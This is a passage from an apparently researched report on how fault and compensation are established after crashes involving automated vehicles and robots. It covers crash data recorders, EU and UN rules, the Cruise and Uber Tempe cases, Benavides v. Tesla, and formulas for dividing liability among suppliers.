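Ordinary recorders may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist because they typically store data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags (Chen and Hynd, 2025, *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*). The EU's text on these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, does not require a car to record anything it has no sensor to measure, so if a manufacturer leaves out a sensor, the evidence it would have provided is missing too.

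The UN rules of June 2026 require a separate data storage system for automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Working-group documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs describe two kinds of record. The system logs time-stamped events, such as when someone switched the automated driving on or off and when the car began a fallback manoeuvre. It also stores continuous movement and sensor data around a trigger such as a collision. Chen and Hynd, who advised the British government on the specification, say the event log can establish whether the system or a person was driving.

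A late correction to the draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), added a requirement to record camera images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it, although amendments in June changed the recording specifications again. For the Waymo that hit a girl in Santa Monica, the 7 seconds before the trigger would cover roughly the last 50 metres of its approach, including the end of the school zone. That is enough to examine some of the driving before the girl appeared, which critics questioned.

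Regulation 185 is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's parties six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Suppliers have objected to the amount of data, and their association, CLEPA, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that storing non-essential data would raise cloud storage costs.

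Storing the data also does not determine who may read it. A regulator may be able to demand the record directly, but an injured person will often need a court order to see it. The working group planned separate guidance on what "readily accessible" means.

### Robots that nobody requires to keep a record

Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to the categories listed by GlobalAutoRegs. It does not cover pavement delivery robots, cleaning machines or home robots, which also have no airbags to trigger an ordinary recorder.

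Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, found no established process for investigating accidents with social robots, their term for robots that work among the public. They also found it hard to count such accidents, and knew that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping centre only because the national press had reported it.

They propose that every robot carry an "ethical black box", so called because it would be unethical not to have one. It would record what the robot senses, the commands it sends to its motors, and its internal state, overwriting the oldest data when full. For Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, the box would store sampled camera images and sound, joint positions, speech, battery level, internet connection and location. It should also store the robot's high-level decisions and the text from its speech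 recogniser, so that an investigator could tell whether the robot misheard a command or disobeyed it.

Winfield and colleagues would then have investigators draw a graph of causes, using a but-for test to check each link. They demonstrate this on an invented case in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen and her assistance robot does not call for help. The black box shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in her home. Its sensors were also producing bad data, almost certainly because a cleaner had been wiping them with disinfectant. Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but the bracelet sent its signal through the same hub, so wearing it would not have helped. The robot had detected the lost connection and asked aloud for help, but Rose probably did not understand the problem.

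The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. Without the recorded data, they would have had only a paramedic's impression that the robot was wandering aimlessly. The researchers invented both the accident and the evidence, so the case illustrates the method but does not show how often it would succeed. They planned to test it on staged accidents with real robots and volunteer witnesses.

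Safety investigations are meant to prevent the next accident, not to assign blame. Aviation investigators keep these purposes separate so that people will speak openly, and the information they collect may be used only for safety. A robot investigation under the same rules could establish exactly what happened but leave the injured person unable to use the findings. US law offers a compromise for accidents investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board. Claimants cannot use the board's conclusions in court, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. The same approach would suit robots, with black-box data open to both sides and interviews kept confidential.

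### A pushchair in front of a poster

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that shows how much an injured person may have to prove. A city uses a fleet of cleaning robots in its pedestrian streets, and one employee monitors several of them from a control centre. Someone parks a colourful pushchair in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern and looks in a shop window. A robot drives into the pushchair, damaging it and slightly injuring the baby.

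The vision software may have mistaken the pushchair for part of the banner. A recent update could explain this. Earlier versions had detected obstacles that weren't there and left areas uncleaned, so the provider raised the confidence the software needed to treat an object as real. Vandals could also have put stickers on the banner to confuse the software, or someone could have blinded the sensors or broken into the robot's controls. The employee may have been supervising badly, or the city may have failed to install an update that fixed the fault. These explanations implicate different defendants, and the baby's family can't prove any of them from what they saw in the street.

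Even with full access to the logs, an expert might not be able to prove fault. The expert could find that the pushchair was missing from the list of detected objects, and could rule out blinded sensors if the raw data looked normal. That might be enough for an initial case. But the pushchair could have had its brake off and rolled into the robot's path. The company could also show that the same robot avoids the same pushchair in slightly different light, and argue that nothing is wrong with the robot. In a companion case about a delivery drone, Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that some machines have no list of detected objects to inspect, because a single network turns sensor data directly into motor commands.

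The formal criteria need much less evidence than this. Under passive safety, a video of the robot driving into a stationary pushchair would be enough to find it at fault, whatever the cause inside the machine. The internal cause matters mainly for deciding which company or person should answer for the failure.

### What European law does about the missing evidence

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes some of this evidence easier to obtain for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.

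The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

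The baby's family could probably argue that driving into a parked pushchair is an obvious malfunction, and the company would then have to show that the pushchair had rolled. But a disclosure order covers only evidence that the company has. If the robot kept no record, there may be little to disclose, and the Directive does not require a black box.

Poor supervision in the control centre is not a product defect, so a claimant would have to prove carelessness under national law. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped such claimants by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

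### When the company holds the video

The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 recorded the whole event. The next day, Cruise met with NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other officials, intending to play them the full video. Cruise later said it had meant to let the "video speak for itself" and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full.

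Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. According to a summary by the programmer Dan Luu, the DMV said that the video it saw ended before the dragging and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Where a recording ends can change a finding of fault as much as where a replay begins. IoT World Today reported that the law firm Cruise hired to investigate the accident concluded that the company's leaders had been "fixated" on correcting reports that their car, and not the human driver's Nissan, had caused it. They were right about the first impact, since the Nissan had thrown the woman into the robotaxi's path. But the robotaxi's worst failure came after it had stopped, so an investigator who saw only the first part of the video could reasonably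 have cleared it.

The outside investigation had limits too. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the law firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report covers internal discussions at Cruise at length but not those at General Motors. When Cruise (2024) released the report, it acknowledged that a judge at California's utilities regulator had ordered the company to file it.

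Cruise later faced penalties for how it reported the crash. Mukherjee and Chang list $112,500 from the utilities regulator for incomplete disclosure, $1.5 million under an agreement with NHTSA, and $500,000 after Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. These penalties came between nine and thirteen months after the crash.

### Can software infer fault from a crash report?

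When no recording is available, the best evidence may be a written report and a sketch. *CrashAgent* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses language models that can also read images to turn NHTSA crash reports into simulations. The system is mainly meant to create test scenarios for automated cars, but it also identifies the driver at fault. It checks this finding by changing that driver's behaviour in the simulation, for example by making the driver brake earlier, until the crash no longer happens.

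This check is weak because changing the other driver's behaviour would often prevent the crash too. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their replay tool contains no traffic law and so cannot identify who started the conflict. The finding of fault therefore depends on the language model's reasoning about who had priority.

Two examples from Li and colleagues show how unreliable that reasoning can be. In one, a car travelling west hits the left side of a car travelling south, and the model finds the first car at fault, partly because vehicles from the right have priority where there is no signal. In the other, two cars reach a junction at about the same time, and the front of the second hits the right side of the first. If both were going straight, the second car came from the right and had priority under the same rule, but the model finds it at fault because the first car was already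 in the junction. Li and colleagues count both answers as correct. Being hit in the side is also poor evidence of priority, since a driver who runs a stop sign may be hit there too.

The speeds and distances in the reconstructions are also guesses, because the program searches for values that produce the reported collision. The reconstructions therefore cannot show whether a driver had a metre to spare. In a test on 50 reports, 92 percent of the simulations contained a crash, but only a little over 60 percent started the road users in the right positions relative to each other.

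Newer models probably read the sketches better than GPT-4o and the other models that Li and colleagues tested, but they cannot recover a speed that nobody recorded. They may also name a culprit when nobody was at fault, a tendency Du and Chen found when testing Audita. For a robotaxi crash in the United States, the report would often be the company's own account, which Koopman suspects lawyers shape more than engineers do.

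## Who pays when the machine, or nobody, is at fault?

Even with good evidence that a machine was at fault, an injured person still needs somebody to pay, because a machine owns nothing. The claim has to go to its manufacturer, a parts supplier, the owner or operator, a human supervisor or an insurer. Apart from proving that one of them was careless, there are four main routes:

| Route | Who pays the injured person | What the injured person must show |
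|---|---|---|
| Product defect | The manufacturer | A defect caused the harm |
| British insurer-first rule | The vehicle's insurer | The vehicle caused the accident while driving itself |
| German keeper liability | The vehicle's keeper, usually through an insurer | The harm arose from the vehicle's operation |
| Manufacturer enterprise liability (proposed) | Manufacturers | The injury arose from an automated vehicle's operation |

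### Proving a defect

In most US states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Some states ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, expect claims to be fairly easy when the automated car broke a traffic law. If it ran a red light because it mistook a green balloon for a green signal, a jury would probably hold the manufacturer liable, even though nobody had foreseen the balloon. The claimant might not have to find the flaw in the software, since properly working cars do not normally run red lights.

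A fleet's low crash rate would probably be a poor defence for a robotaxi company in court. General Motors once argued that its pickup trucks with side-mounted fuel tanks were safer overall than rival trucks. Juries considered only the side impacts that had hurt the people suing, and one awarded $101 million in punitive damages.

### Paying without proof of fault

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. This spares the injured person a dispute about software, although the insurer can reduce the payment if the injured person's own carelessness contributed to the accident.

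The injured person must still show that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident, and the Act gives no test for deciding this. The Waymo standing at a corner in Denver helped cause the crash behind it, in the broad sense of "cause". Volvo raised a similar question in 2015 when it promised to accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Marchant and Bazzi point out that this promise, read literally, would require Volvo to repair another driver's already dented bumper if that driver deliberately hit a Volvo in autonomous mode.

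Germany makes a vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it for their own purposes, liable for injuries arising from its operation. The keeper's main defence is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event, so it rarely matters whether a human or a computer was driving. The law caps the total for deaths and injuries in one accident at €5 million, or €10 million if automated driving caused the harm. A victim's carelessness reduces the payment, but German law generally does not hold children under ten responsible for their part in a motor accident. If the nine-year-old hit by a Waymo in Santa Monica had been hit in Germany, her running into the road would probably not have reduced her claim.

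Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a more radical change in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2019. Once highly automated vehicles were common, manufacturers would pay into a fund to compensate people injured in the vehicles' operation, and those people could no longer sue the manufacturers in the ordinary way. Nobody would need to decide whether a vehicle had driven badly, but manufacturers would also pay for crashes their vehicles did nothing to cause.

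### Europe's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. The claimant still has to establish a defect, but the disclosure orders and presumptions described earlier can help. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, explain that the Directive covers software, including AI, and compensates psychological harm and lost data as well as physical damage. Manufacturers are also liable for defects that arise while the product is under their control, for example because they failed to supply a security update.

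The Directive works through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists three countries that had finished by August (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts and twelve that had no draft. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In countries that miss the deadline, an injured person may have to rely on the old national law for some time.

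The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from 9 December. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A robotaxi built in 2025 could therefore move to the new rules because of a software update in 2027, and its owner and manufacturer may disagree about whether the update was substantial.

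National laws will also differ on the development risk defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Freeman and colleagues report that Germany and most of the other countries with published texts keep this defence, while Finland's draft does not include it. If driving software that learns from data fails in a rare situation that no known test would have revealed, the manufacturer might escape liability in Germany but have to pay in Finland.

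Claims against a careless operator or supervisor still depend on national law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for EU legislation to fill the gap left by the withdrawn AI Liability Directive.

### One claim, three regimes

Suppose that a pedestrian loses 100,000 in a collision, and a court puts 30 percent of the fault on the machine and 70 percent on the pedestrian. The payment depends on the regime:

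| Regime | Pedestrian receives | Pedestrian bears |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Comparative fault with a bar at 50 percent | 0 | 100,000 |
| Strict liability, ignoring the victim's fault | 100,000 | 0 |
| Strict liability, reduced for the victim's fault | 30,000 | 70,000 |

Under the bar, a pedestrian with 49 percent of the fault receives 51,000, but one with 51 percent receives nothing. A formal criterion that calculated shares would therefore need to be very accurate near the bar, but the causal measures described earlier can change by far more than two percentage points when someone chooses a different default move or adds a variable.

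Talley finds in an economic model that strict liability gives human road users too little reason to be careful if victims are paid in full regardless of their own conduct. Reducing payments to careless victims solves this problem, but the automated car's side still pays for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Talley argues that this cost could discourage people from switching to automated cars, since human drivers do not bear it under the negligence rules that US states mostly apply to them.

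### When everyone complied

Under negligence, the victim bears the cost of an accident that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Suppose a child steps out from behind a van and is hit by a car that was travelling at a reasonable speed and braked properly. A careful human driver would also have hit the child, and the child is too young to blame. If the parents were not careless either, nobody is at fault and the child receives nothing from the driver's side.

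A more accurate fault criterion would not help this child. RSS lets a car drive as if hidden pedestrians will stay out of the road, because traffic could hardly move otherwise. Everyone who travels by car benefits from that assumption, but the child is the one hurt when it is wrong. This seems a good reason to compensate the child without asking who was at fault, as German keeper liability would.

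Strict product liability would not help either, because a car that was as safe as people were entitled to expect is not defective.

People who buy or use the machines would bear the cost of compensating more victims. Marchant and Bazzi cite an estimate that crash liability would make up 5 to 34 percent of the annual cost of owning an automated vehicle if manufacturers passed it on. The estimate rested on rough guesses, and its wide range shows how uncertain this cost was in 2020.

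### Could a better machine always have avoided it?

Marchant and Bazzi worry most about crashes that involve an automated car but that somebody else caused. An automated car may see further and react faster than a person, so a claimant can argue that the car should have avoided almost any crash. This argument applies to more crashes as the cars improve.

At 50 km/h, an automated car that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 19 metres, so it cannot stop in time if a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. If a competitor then sells a car that responds in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which stops in about 13.5 metres, a pedestrian hit by the first manufacturer's next model can argue that a safer design was available. Marchant and Bazzi expect courts to compare automated cars mainly with each other, so showing that a human driver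 needs 30 metres to stop would not help the manufacturer.

Claims against manufacturers can rise while total liability falls. For example, manufacturers might be liable for 20 of 1,000 crashes with human drivers, but for 100 of the 200 crashes that would happen with automated cars instead. Claims against manufacturers would rise fivefold, but there would be 800 fewer crashes, most of which drivers' insurers would have paid for. Manufacturers could recover the cost by raising car prices, while owners would pay less for insurance.

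Marchant and Bazzi explain that the law lets a claimant compare a car only with reasonable alternative designs that existed when the manufacturer designed it. They doubt that this protects manufacturers much, because an expert who knows how the crash happened can usually suggest a few lines of code that would have prevented it. Writing those lines takes little work, but the manufacturer must also test them, and they may cause new mistakes, such as the unnecessary braking for which Zoox recalled its software. A court that considered the testing and the new mistakes would reject many arguments that the manufacturer could have added such code.

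Marchant and Bazzi take General Motors' settlement with the motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson as a sign that companies will pay even when their cars are not at fault. The settlement is weak evidence for this, because the car had moved back into the gap Nilsson had entered and he may have had a good claim.

Some of the expansion is desirable. Car manufacturers already pay for some injuries in crashes they did not cause, if a reasonable design would have protected the occupants better. If an inexpensive software change would prevent a machine from hitting careless pedestrians, holding the manufacturer liable encourages it to make that change.

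### Safe harbours

A safe harbour would protect a manufacturer from some or all claims if its machine met a stated standard. A formal criterion is an obvious candidate, since a company could check its compliance before selling the car. Marchant and Bazzi favour agreed safety standards, which would give juries something to measure a car against and could reduce the risk of punitive damages. In case standards are not enough, they mention a compensation scheme like the one Congress created for childhood vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits had begun to drive manufacturers out of the market. They consider a ban on all product liability claims too extreme.

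One objection to a complete safe harbour is that it removes the reason to do better than the standard. If regulators accepted a response time of 0.5 seconds, a manufacturer could keep its cars at 0.5 seconds even after 0.2 seconds had become cheap to achieve. US federal vehicle safety law currently avoids this problem by stating that compliance with a federal safety standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability.

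A safe harbour would also cover only what its criterion measures. A car could meet every requirement for emergency braking and then drag a pedestrian along the road, as Cruise's robotaxi did. The protection would leave injured people to bear the loss unless someone else paid them. A narrower version would protect compliant manufacturers from punitive damages, their greatest financial risk, but still compensate victims.

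### The supervisor in Tempe

People are bad at supervising a machine that almost never requires them to intervene, and the task gets harder as the machine improves. Yet it is tempting to blame the supervisor for a collision. Marchant and Bazzi cite a 1949 case about an aeroplane on autopilot, in which the court held that those in charge must still keep a proper lookout. The American Association for Justice, which represents claimants' lawyers, describes the supervisor as a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

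The best-documented example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report (2019) reconstructed what Uber's test car did:

| Seconds before impact | The car's software |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
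| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle, but does not expect her to enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognises a bicycle fully in the car's path and begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would continue crossing. It could not classify her as a pedestrian because she was not near a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

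The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when it first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, about 50 metres ahead. With a response time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in about 32 metres. Even if it had begun to respond only 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at about 23 mph instead of 39 mph.

Marchant and Bazzi write that a human driver would probably have hit Herzberg too, which would clear the car of fault under the substitution test. But Tempe police concluded that the operator could have avoided the crash by watching the road.

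The safety board concluded that the crash probably happened because the operator was distracted by a mobile phone and failed to watch the road. It found that Uber contributed by assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The board also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

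Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Holding Vasquez partly responsible was reasonable, since watching the road was the operator's main task. But Uber chose to rely on one person to handle emergencies while knowing that people lose concentration. A criterion limited to the last few seconds before the collision would cover the operator's inattention and the software's errors, but not Uber's staffing decision.

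### One-third of the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise it, so it is not an automated driving system in the sense used here. McGee dropped a phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction with a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle.

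Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The claimants said Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla.

The jury set compensation at about $129 million. In Florida, each party generally pays only its own share, so Tesla owed a third of that:

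$$0.33\times129\approx42.6\ \text{million dollars}$$

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, for a total of about $243 million. More than four-fifths of the total therefore reflected how badly the jury thought Tesla had behaved, which a party's causal share does not measure. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal.

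When each party pays only in proportion to its fault, victims can be left without full compensation if the party with the larger share has little money. McGee's 67 percent came to about $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay or insure. He had settled separately with the claimants before the trial. Under joint and several liability, which makes each responsible party liable for the whole loss, the claimants could have sought all the compensation from Tesla. This rule protects victims better, but it can make a company with a small share of the fault pay for nearly the whole loss.

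### Dividing the bill among suppliers

A manufacturer that has paid may want its suppliers to contribute. Some supply contracts state who pays for which kinds of failure. Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi (2026), in *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, propose a calculation that such contracts could include. It compares each component with its specification, so each supplier is judged against what it promised to deliver.

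The method first looks for the smallest groups of components that would have prevented the failure if they had all met their specifications. It then measures how far the system would still have been from safety if everything in the group except one component had been fixed. For component $X$, the share is

$$\varphi_X=\omega\,\frac{1}{|B_X|}\sum_{K\in B_X}\mathrm{depth}(t+K)$$

Each $K$ is a set of other components that would have prevented the failure if fixed together with $X$, and $B_X$ is the collection of these sets. The term $\mathrm{depth}(t+K)$ is how far the system remains in failure when everything in $K$ is fixed but $X$ is not. The factor $\omega$ scales the shares so they add up to 1.

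In one of their examples, an automatic braking system multiplies readings from a speedometer and a radar to set the braking force. It fails if the force reaches 250 units, and it has reached 326. All three components are outside their tolerances:

| Components brought within tolerance | Braking force | Amount above 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 326 | 76 |
| Speedometer | 262 | 12 |
| Radar | 297.5 | 47.5 |
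| Controller | 317 | 67 |
| Speedometer and radar | 239.5 | None |
| Speedometer and controller | 253 | 3 |
| Radar and controller | 288.5 | 38.5 |

The speedometer and the radar are the only pair of components whose repair prevents the failure. If only the radar is fixed, the faulty speedometer keeps the force 47.5 units too high, and if only the speedometer is fixed, the faulty radar keeps it 12 units too high. The speedometer's supplier therefore bears $47.5/59.5$, or about 80 percent, of the compensation, and the radar's supplier bears about 20 percent. If the manufacturer had paid the pedestrian 30,000 in the earlier claim, it could recover about 24,000 from the first supplier and 6,000 from the second.

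The controller's supplier pays nothing, although its product was also faulty. A slightly higher failure limit would change that. If the limit were 254 units instead of 250, fixing the speedometer and the controller would also prevent the failure, and the shares would become about 77 percent for the speedometer and 12 percent each for the radar and the controller. Suppliers would therefore have good reason to argue over the exact limit before signing the contract.

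Aryan and colleagues compared their method with the Shapley value, which takes much longer to calculate as the number of components grows. They generated 1,000 random systems for each size from 5 to 14 components. When they considered groups of up to three components, the two methods' shares differed substantially in at most about 7 percent of cases. The systems were simple mathematical ones, so the test provides little evidence about driving software, where it may be hard to specify what a component should have done.

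The method also assumes that the system would have worked if every component had met its specification. Suppliers owe nothing for components that meet their specifications, so the manufacturer pays for a failure in the overall design. In Tempe, the radar and lidar detected Herzberg in time, and the one-second delay worked as Uber intended. Uber would have had to pay for its own design, and suppliers whose parts had met their specifications would have owed nothing.
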